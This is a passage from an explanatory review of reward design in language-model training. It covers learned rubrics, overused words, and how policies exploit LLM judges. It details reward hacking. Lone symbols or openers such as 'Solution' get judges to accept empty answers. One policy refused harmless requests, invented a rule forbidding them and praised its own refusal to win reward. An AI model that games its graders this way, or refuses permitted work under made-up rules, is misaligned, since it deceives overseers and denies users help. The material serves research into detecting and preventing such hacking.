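The scores for papers come from three successive sets of rubrics, and each model's overall score is its worst result among them. This guards against a model that has learned to satisfy only one set. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on but 7.0 on the next set, where the untrained model scored 10.4. A second round of training, on both sets, reversed most of that drop.

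In a blind comparison of paper sections, readers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2. Chance alone would produce a result this favourable less than once in a thousand tries. The main concern is not the small sample but that the readers were the study's own authors, judging sections written for their own papers. They knew the subject well, but they also knew which faults the training was meant to remove and might have recognised its effects. In another comparison by the authors, on stories, the trained model won 19 to 1. Both results suggest that training improved this model, but they don't show that it writes as well as an expert.

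Training helped much less on Wikipedia sections. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge, since a weak judge can't apply a good rubric. When they used Qwen3.5-27B as a judge, it scored a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones even with the learned rubrics. The task may also have been harder for a small model. The model was given only the article's title and the section's heading, so it had to recall the facts, and a better rubric can't supply facts it doesn't know.

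The method needs good examples to learn from. Expert papers and novels are easy to find, but there may be no similar collection of ideal replies to people asking for personal advice. LLM judges were also poor at tracking measurable features of style such as sentence length, so Li and colleagues used code to compute a separate reward for those features.

### Words and phrases that evaluators reward

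Some surface preferences are too weak to notice in any one comparison. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that a version of Llama used much more often after instruction and preference training. "Nuanced", for example, became more than 80 times as common. They then made 30 pairs of scientific abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair were similar in content and length, but one had many more of these words.

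People chose the abstract with more of the words in 52.4 per cent of about 4,000 ratings. Training could magnify this small preference into a noticeable habit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4 per cent corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured abstract by e^(0.096/0.05), or about 7, though real training may stop well short of that optimum.

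Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the phrase "rather than" was about seven times as frequent in language-processing papers in 2026 as in 2019. GPT-6 used it about twice as often as the 2026 papers did when it wrote papers from the same titles and abstracts.

To test whether evaluators reward the phrase, they gave four Skywork-Reward-V2 models sentences from real papers, with and without the "rather than" clause. Because deleting the clause also shortens the sentence, they included a third version with an ordinary clause of the same length. They report that the reward models favoured the construction, as did the human and machine raters behind open preference datasets. A reward model can therefore do well on RM-Bench and still favour a particular phrasing.

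Two of the authors, who couldn't see where each sentence came from, found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. But the average paper contained eight uses, so about half of the papers had at least one that annoyed a given reader. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that pairwise preferences don't capture this annoyance. A single use may make an answer look careful, and comparing two answers at a time doesn't show that the same phrase appears in thousands of others.

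Their evidence doesn't settle the cause. Tülu 3, an open model whose training stages researchers can examine, used the phrase no more often after preference training than before. If preference training causes the habit in commercial models, it must do so through data or methods that their developers haven't published.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a specific reward. It reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Most of the uses were harmless metaphors, and OpenAI didn't look into them closely until they became more common in GPT-5.4.

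Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting, which instructed the model to be playful. The setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response from outside that setting.

The personality's instructions could explain some of this, but OpenAI also audited the training rewards by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

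This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much mentioning a goblin raised the reward. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the word may have been partly a by-product of the style OpenAI wanted. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the reward. A reward model or an LLM judge seems likely for a quality like nerdiness, but the episode isn't firm evidence about either.

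OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce a habit like this when developers reuse a model's answers as examples. It found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the example data for GPT-5.5, and "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused.

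OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid them.

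## How do models exploit an LLM judge during training?

Training can exploit a judge's slight preference for long or flattering answers, but it can also lead a policy to text on which the judge fails completely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was learning to solve reasoning problems, and a judge with 72 billion parameters compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

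### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such answers on ten existing judges, using five sets of questions that ranged from school arithmetic to general reasoning. Four were a single character (a space, a full stop, a comma or a colon). The other six were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Since none of them answers a question, a judge makes an error whenever it accepts one.

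The table shows how often some of the judges made that error and how well they agreed with people about ordinary answers. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
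| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Retrained Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5 72B's judgments matched people's almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted more than four times as many empty answers, such as a lone colon. An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal this weakness, because a model that is trying to solve a problem rarely gives such an answer.

Larger judges weren't reliably safer either. Among Qwen2.5 models that were competent judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted the fewest empty answers, and the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, cut the largest model's error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero. Perhaps a capable judge given the question solves it, finds that its solution matches the reference, and accepts the empty answer. Removing the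 question helped much less on general reasoning, where the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent and a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer.

### Which flaw does training find first?

A list of a judge's errors doesn't show which of them a policy will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a small judge with extra fine-tuning drifted away from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 training iterations. The reward from the same judge without the extra fine-tuning did not drift, even though it also accepted many meaningless answers in tests.

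Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N · p · f.

A pattern yields about N × p × f rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate, or how often it wrongly accepts the pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 1 per cent of answers and passes 90 per cent of the time yields about 2.3 rewards per step. One that makes up 4 per cent and passes only 40 per cent of the time yields about 4.1, so the policy should exploit the second pattern first.

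To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, including lone symbols, random characters, bare claims to be correct and fake system messages.

Without intervention, the model almost never wrote any of these patterns, which made up 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They trained three versions of the starting policy so that every pattern appeared once at each rate, which changed p without changing f.

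A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by 5 percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produces it. The false-positive rate alone was enough to identify that pattern in six of the runs, and the policy's rate alone in two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure but was not the highest on either rate.

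A pattern had usually earned several hundred rewards before it took over, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time that took. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns per run and recorded their predictions before training. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, exposure predicted which pattern would be exploited first.

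Exposure also explains why models exploited the more accurate judge more often. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9 per cent accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 per cent for the original, but it accepted a lone "{" on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. In training runs with the same starting policies and hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

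A model can replace the exploit it learns first with another one later in training. In four of the two-pattern runs, the more common pattern took over first, but in three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by the end. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage.

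The evidence comes from one small policy and from patterns already known to researchers. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice, although the two-pattern runs used only 3 to 3.8 per cent. A larger policy may find exploits that nobody has listed, and a developer can't measure the exposure of an unknown pattern. Judges also differ widely. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, one accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 per cent of problems, while the other accepted no pattern on more than 1.5 per cent.

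### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs in which the model exploited the judge used hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took over. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, while exploits on hard problems began at exposures as low as 1.9.

The way GRPO compares answers explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, giving those a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above the mean. The standard deviation, in the version that divides by seven instead of eight, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives

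advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An answer has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, but 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An accepted exploit on a hard problem is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so the update pushes strongly towards it. Early in training, answers accepted by the vulnerable judges had advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

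Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the judge rejects ordinary answers. Suppose an empty answer passes 60 per cent of the time. The vulnerable judges at first accepted about 20 per cent of all answers to hard problems, so an empty answer would be three times as likely to earn a reward as a typical attempt. They accepted 61 to 67 per cent of answers to easy problems, so there an empty answer would do slightly worse than an attempt and training would discourage it. Lyu and colleagues recorded a prediction that the policy in one run would exploit a fake system message. The judge accepted the message 30 per cent of the time, but it also accepted 26 per cent of the policy's ordinary output, so the message brought almost no advantage and never spread.

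The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the gap. If difficulty is the main cause, developers face a tradeoff, because a policy learns less from problems it already solves.

### Biases that accompany good answers

It is easy to recognise a lone bracket as an exploit. In open-ended tasks, a judge's bias gets mixed up with real quality, and nobody can see the true score. Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to separate the two. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks only whether a chosen feature is present. The policy's reward is

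reward = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The "clean" judge may have biases of its own, but any gap between the reward and the clean score comes from the added one.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The rewarded features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature led to hacking. They dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two measures had passed set thresholds: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

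| Dataset | Added bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
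| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that an answer with a high clean score has the feature, divided by the odds that an answer with a low clean score has it. If 10 per cent of good answers and 17 per cent of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54.

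On both datasets, onset came earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training on quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy collects the bonus more often. In the terms of Lyu and colleagues, learning the real task raises p. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so training on the clean score worked against it for hundreds of steps. This pattern rests on only six onsets, though, and rarity may also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is why blessings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench never became common.

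After hacking began, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to produce each feature, it produced the layout in 66 per cent of attempts and each of the others in at least 95 per cent.

The last column gives scores on IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the VerInstruct models and on HealthBench for the others. The starting model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Every added bias lowered the score by several points compared with clean training, and self-praise lowered it to well below the starting model's. The damage may not show up on a general benchmark: on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained one's 8.5.

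### Blind spots that spread to new questions

A judge that rejects correct answers can do as much harm as one that accepts wrong answers, even when the policy exploits nothing. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering gave a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model was right more than half the time.

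At its normal setting, Yue and Vance's main judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35 per cent of answers and rejected any it gave less than about a 98 per cent chance of being correct. When asked for the capital of the Roman Republic, a model that correctly answered "Rome" received no reward, because the judge gave that answer a 96 per cent chance.

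The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama, the larger model, answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the 187 other capitals of former states that it had previously named correctly, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals it had refused to name, so training hadn't erased the information.

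To confirm the cause, they made a grader that copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the grader's verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 5 per cent of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90 per cent when it rejected them all.

The policy can also exaggerate a judge's tendencies. One judge rejected 84 per cent of correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with it refused 89 per cent of questions about former states but only 5 per cent of those about present-day ones. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate were similar to those of models trained with equally strict random rejections, so a developer watching only these figures would not have noticed that it refused most questions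 about former states.

When a grader's errors are specific to individual answers, they hardly spread to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no visible pattern. The model memorised the individual mistakes that were rewarded, so after training the grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of its wrong answers to the training questions but only 35 to 36 per cent of its wrong answers to new questions, about what chance would give.

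A judge's preference for surface features such as length or layout spreads to new questions because the policy can reproduce those features in any answer, whereas a judge's mistake about one fact stays with that fact. In all 8 runs with judges that favoured long answers, the trained models wrote longer answers to new questions.

The experiments cover only short answers. When Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear how often such blind spots arise in open-ended writing.

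### Do stronger judges help?

Stronger judges usually delay or reduce exploitation, but they don't end it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Across 12 pairings of trained model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 percentage points, but the share of answers the judge accepted rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it. A 1-billion-parameter judge came to accept 100 per cent of the smaller model's answers as that model's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent.

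These policies wrote fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step is right until the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A filter for empty answers would not catch solutions like this.

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict this across families. When Wang trained the same policy against each of three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrong acceptances rose by 37, 67 and 85 per cent of the largest possible rise.

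Models can still exploit a judge that grades with a detailed rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and scientific questions. During training, both judges began to mark more of the rubric's criteria as met, and a panel of reference judges checked these new marks. The panel rejected fewer of the stronger judge's new marks, but still rejected a substantial share of them throughout training.

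Judges that reason before scoring can fail in a more worrying way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Every policy trained with a judge that scored without reasoning first ended in severe reward hacking. Its training reward approached the maximum while its gold-standard score fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and giving a judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent it.

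With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, but Liu and colleagues found that one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was exploiting the judge. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy, which emerged only after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the strategy didn't stop the gold-standard judge from rewarding it.

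The strategy also worked against a judge that was not used in training. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. A high score from a second LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, since an exploit learned against one judge may work on others.

### Penalties on the policy

A developer can also limit what the policy learns, usually with a KL penalty, but this has a mixed record of preventing judge exploitation. It worked for the mathematics model of Ackermann and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent hacking. Yue and Vance used one in their main experiments, and the blind spots still spread. That isn't surprising, because the penalty does little to discourage an ordinary reply like "I don't know".

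Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation as an alternative. The gradient gives the direction and steepness with which the average reward J changes as the model's parameters φ change. Their method subtracts a penalty for steepness:

maximise J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where ‖∇J(φ)‖ is the length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks of the reward. An answer that fools a judge with a particular arrangement of brackets may lose its reward after a small change, while a good explanation remains good after minor rewording. Penalising steepness guides training towards broad peaks, where the reward is more likely to be accurate.

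Calculating the penalty's effect exactly would take a lot of computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again and use the difference to estimate the effect. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

With an LLM judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8 per cent accuracy on school mathematics using gradient regularisation, compared with 55.5 per cent using a KL penalty. A model a third of the size reached 41.0 per cent with gradient regularisation, 24.2 per cent with a KL penalty and 20.7 per cent with neither. Accuracy was higher when rule-based checking replaced the judge and gradient regularisation was kept, at 75.7 per cent for the larger model and 56.2 per cent for the smaller. With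 gradient regularisation, a policy trained with a weaker judge was also as good as one trained with a stronger judge and no penalty.

In the unregularised runs, the gradient grew as hacking began, so a developer could monitor it as a warning sign. But Ackermann and colleagues caution that a reward may also have broad peaks in the wrong place, where their method could encourage hacking, though they saw no such case. A steady preference for longer answers might create such a peak, since a long answer stays long after small changes to its wording.

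### Juries, patches and critics

Using several judges works as a safeguard only if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals, and the two models trained with it lost 85 and 95 per cent of the category. Among four judges from four developers, 76 to 88 per cent of each judge's wrong rejections were shared by at least two of the other three.

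Asking one judge repeatedly can make it accept more bad answers. When Zhao and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, it accepted 87.6 per cent of empty answers on school arithmetic, up from 12.8 per cent. Voting doesn't remove a bias that all the votes share, because it only averages out random noise.

Retraining a judge on a known exploit can work well. Zhao and colleagues trained the judge in the last row of the earlier table on 160,000 ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. It learned to reject empty answers that weren't in its training data and remained accurate on ordinary ones. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an added check on style stopped another exploit, in which an agent in training had learned to overwhelm its LLM judge by filling its output with increasingly complex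 code.

However, blocking a single exploit may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the winning pattern in two of their runs, then trained again. The policy exploited a different pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

A more general defence gives the judge help that improves along with the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model as both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which didn't change during training, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the answer was correct. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so it gained by exposing errors that the judge would have missed.

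Without the critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when a rule checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

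The critic was meant to guard against the judge's biases, but it could exploit them too. In early trials its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. For this defence to work, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also prevented it from fully explaining complicated errors.

### Checking the judge before training

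Developers can use audits to look for weaknesses in a judge before paying for a training run. To estimate exposure, Lyu and colleagues needed only to sample 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5 per cent of what one run generates, and test each pattern on the judge. To check for wrong rejections, Yue and Vance recommend that the developer collect the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, have the judge score them, and count the rejections by kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably learn to give up on those questions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also proposes an audit for identifying a dangerous verifier before training.

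How badly a policy will fool a judge is harder to predict. Wang used eight judge-and-policy pairings to select a promising statistic, then tested it on three new judges. It was no better a predictor than the judge's ordinary accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones, but three judges were too few for a firm conclusion.

The strategy of inventing rules in the experiment by Liu and colleagues took hundreds of steps to develop, so no audit of the starting policy would have found it. Developers therefore also need to read answers throughout training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs without seeing the clean scores. It found the hacking in all six CHERRL runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the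 six runs.

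## When does a hand-crafted reward still work?

Hand-crafted rewards are still common, and for some tasks they are the standard choice. They work when they compare an answer with a good reference, test whether the answer is correct, or steer a feature towards a target range instead of always rewarding more of it.

### Matching words with a reference answer

The strongest evidence for a simple text score concerns BLEU, a measure that researchers use to evaluate machine translation. Like ROUGE, it counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference:

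BLEU = BP · exp(¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)).

Here pₙ is the proportion of the answer's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, with each sequence counted at most as many times as it appears there. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the answer's length and r is the reference's.

Suppose the reference is again "the court rejected the appeal on Monday". BLEU gives an exact copy a score of 1, and both cutting and padding lower it. Stopping after "the court rejected the" scores 0.47, because the brevity penalty applies even though every word matches. Writing the whole sentence twice scores 0.43, because the second copy gets no credit and lowers the proportion of matches. But "the court allowed the appeal on Monday" scores 0.49, so BLEU ranks a false statement above both the unfinished copy and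 the repeated one.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often BLEU agreed with about 900 votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. With five references, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 for always picking the longer answer and 76.7 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports 75.6 per cent in its introduction but 77.6 in its detailed results, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. Either gap is small, since each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

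However, BLEU needed good references, and strong language models wrote them. For example, one user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The model-written reference had a heading for each language and gave the correct figure, 6.1 billion. BLEU has no information about population, but by comparing answers with this reference, it scored one that labelled its languages and gave the right figure above one with wrong figures.

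BLEU was much less useful when its reference came from a weaker model. It agreed with users more than 72 per cent of the time with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9 per cent with one from a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, which was worse than the longer-answer rule. Long references also reduced agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement was only 69.5 per cent. Chang and colleagues suggest that a long reference adds so many unmatched phrases that they obscure the differences between two answers.

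### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote about 45 per cent of the references in the larger set, and language models wrote the rest. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

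| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama. The random rewards show that the Qwen gains didn't come from running GRPO alone.

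The last row makes the result less surprising. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same references, with as many training steps, matched or beat using BLEU as the reward on the Qwen models and did about equally well on Llama. Most of the benefit probably came from the references, which a developer can also use without reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods optimise so differently that no comparison between them is strictly fair.

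The policy trained with BLEU didn't learn to pad its answers, unlike policies trained on word counts. On average, the larger Qwen model wrote 686 tokens after training with BLEU, 554 with the reward model and 947 after one pass of imitation. The BLEU policy's answers to factual questions were about as accurate as the reward-model policy's on one dataset and more accurate on two others. It started 27 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1 per cent of the references contained that word, so the habit is unlikely to have come from BLEU.

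Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had written them. One rated the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 52.5 per cent. This is weaker support than it sounds, because ties count in BLEU's favour and both raters co-wrote the study.

BLEU's main practical advantage is that it is fast and inexpensive. A fast implementation scores an answer in 0.8 milliseconds, about 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The references cost much less than a large set of human labels. Chang and colleagues paid about $350 to have several commercial models write extra references for all 50,000 prompts.

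The improvement depended on where the references came from. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 with the original mixture of references and 42.4 with Claude's. With Gemini's long references it scored only 34.6, almost exactly what it had scored before training. References from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's, at 41.9, so references don't always have to come from the best model.

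BLEU fails when correct answers can look very different, which is probably why its scores matched users' judgments poorly on mathematical and reasoning questions. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) also uses BLEU as a reward, but for models that take speech as input. It tests adding the reference to each GRPO group to guide the policy early in training.

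### When copying the reference makes answers worse

Training on word overlap can still make a model worse, as it did for the summarisers trained on ROUGE. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) used ROUGE-L as the reward to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give long answers to questions and instructions. The model's average rating from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.59 to 3.37. For a model half the size, it fell from 3.21 to 2.62.

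The references may explain why this experiment turned out so differently from Chang's. They came from Reddit, an older OpenAI model and web documents, while the Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate these references cut its rating to 2.59, so GPT-4 apparently rated the model's own answers higher than text like the references. Rewarding overlap would then train the policy to write worse. In Chang's experiments, imitation improved every model. But the two studies also used different overlap scores and prompts, so the references may not be the only cause.

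PrefBERT, a small learned scorer with 150 million parameters, did much better with the same references. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts how a person would rate the answer. Li, Chang and colleagues trained it on 19,000 rated examples by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the rating, rescaled to 0–1. As a reward, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rating to 3.98. A reward model about 20 times PrefBERT's size reached 3.99, but the policy trained with it wrote longer answers, which may have inflated GPT-4's ratings. A reference can therefore help even when its wording is not worth copying, if the scorer can compare meanings.

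### Checking whether the answer is correct

For mathematics and code, a developer can often directly test the quality that matters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever they could validate an answer and a reward model elsewhere. DeepSeek expected the rules to be more reliable because they are hard to manipulate.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January of that year, showed how far such rules could go. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and no example solutions, using the reward

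reward = accuracy + format.

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Correctness and format had equal weight in the reward.

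R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although neither rule rewarded length. The accuracy rule is hand-crafted, but unlike a word count, it rewards extra text only if that text helps the model reach the right answer.

DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model on these tasks because it had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also said that retraining the reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process.

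The rules didn't reward readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a surface feature to the reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. The feature can't exceed 1, so its influence is limited.

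DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests. It chose training pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. It found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

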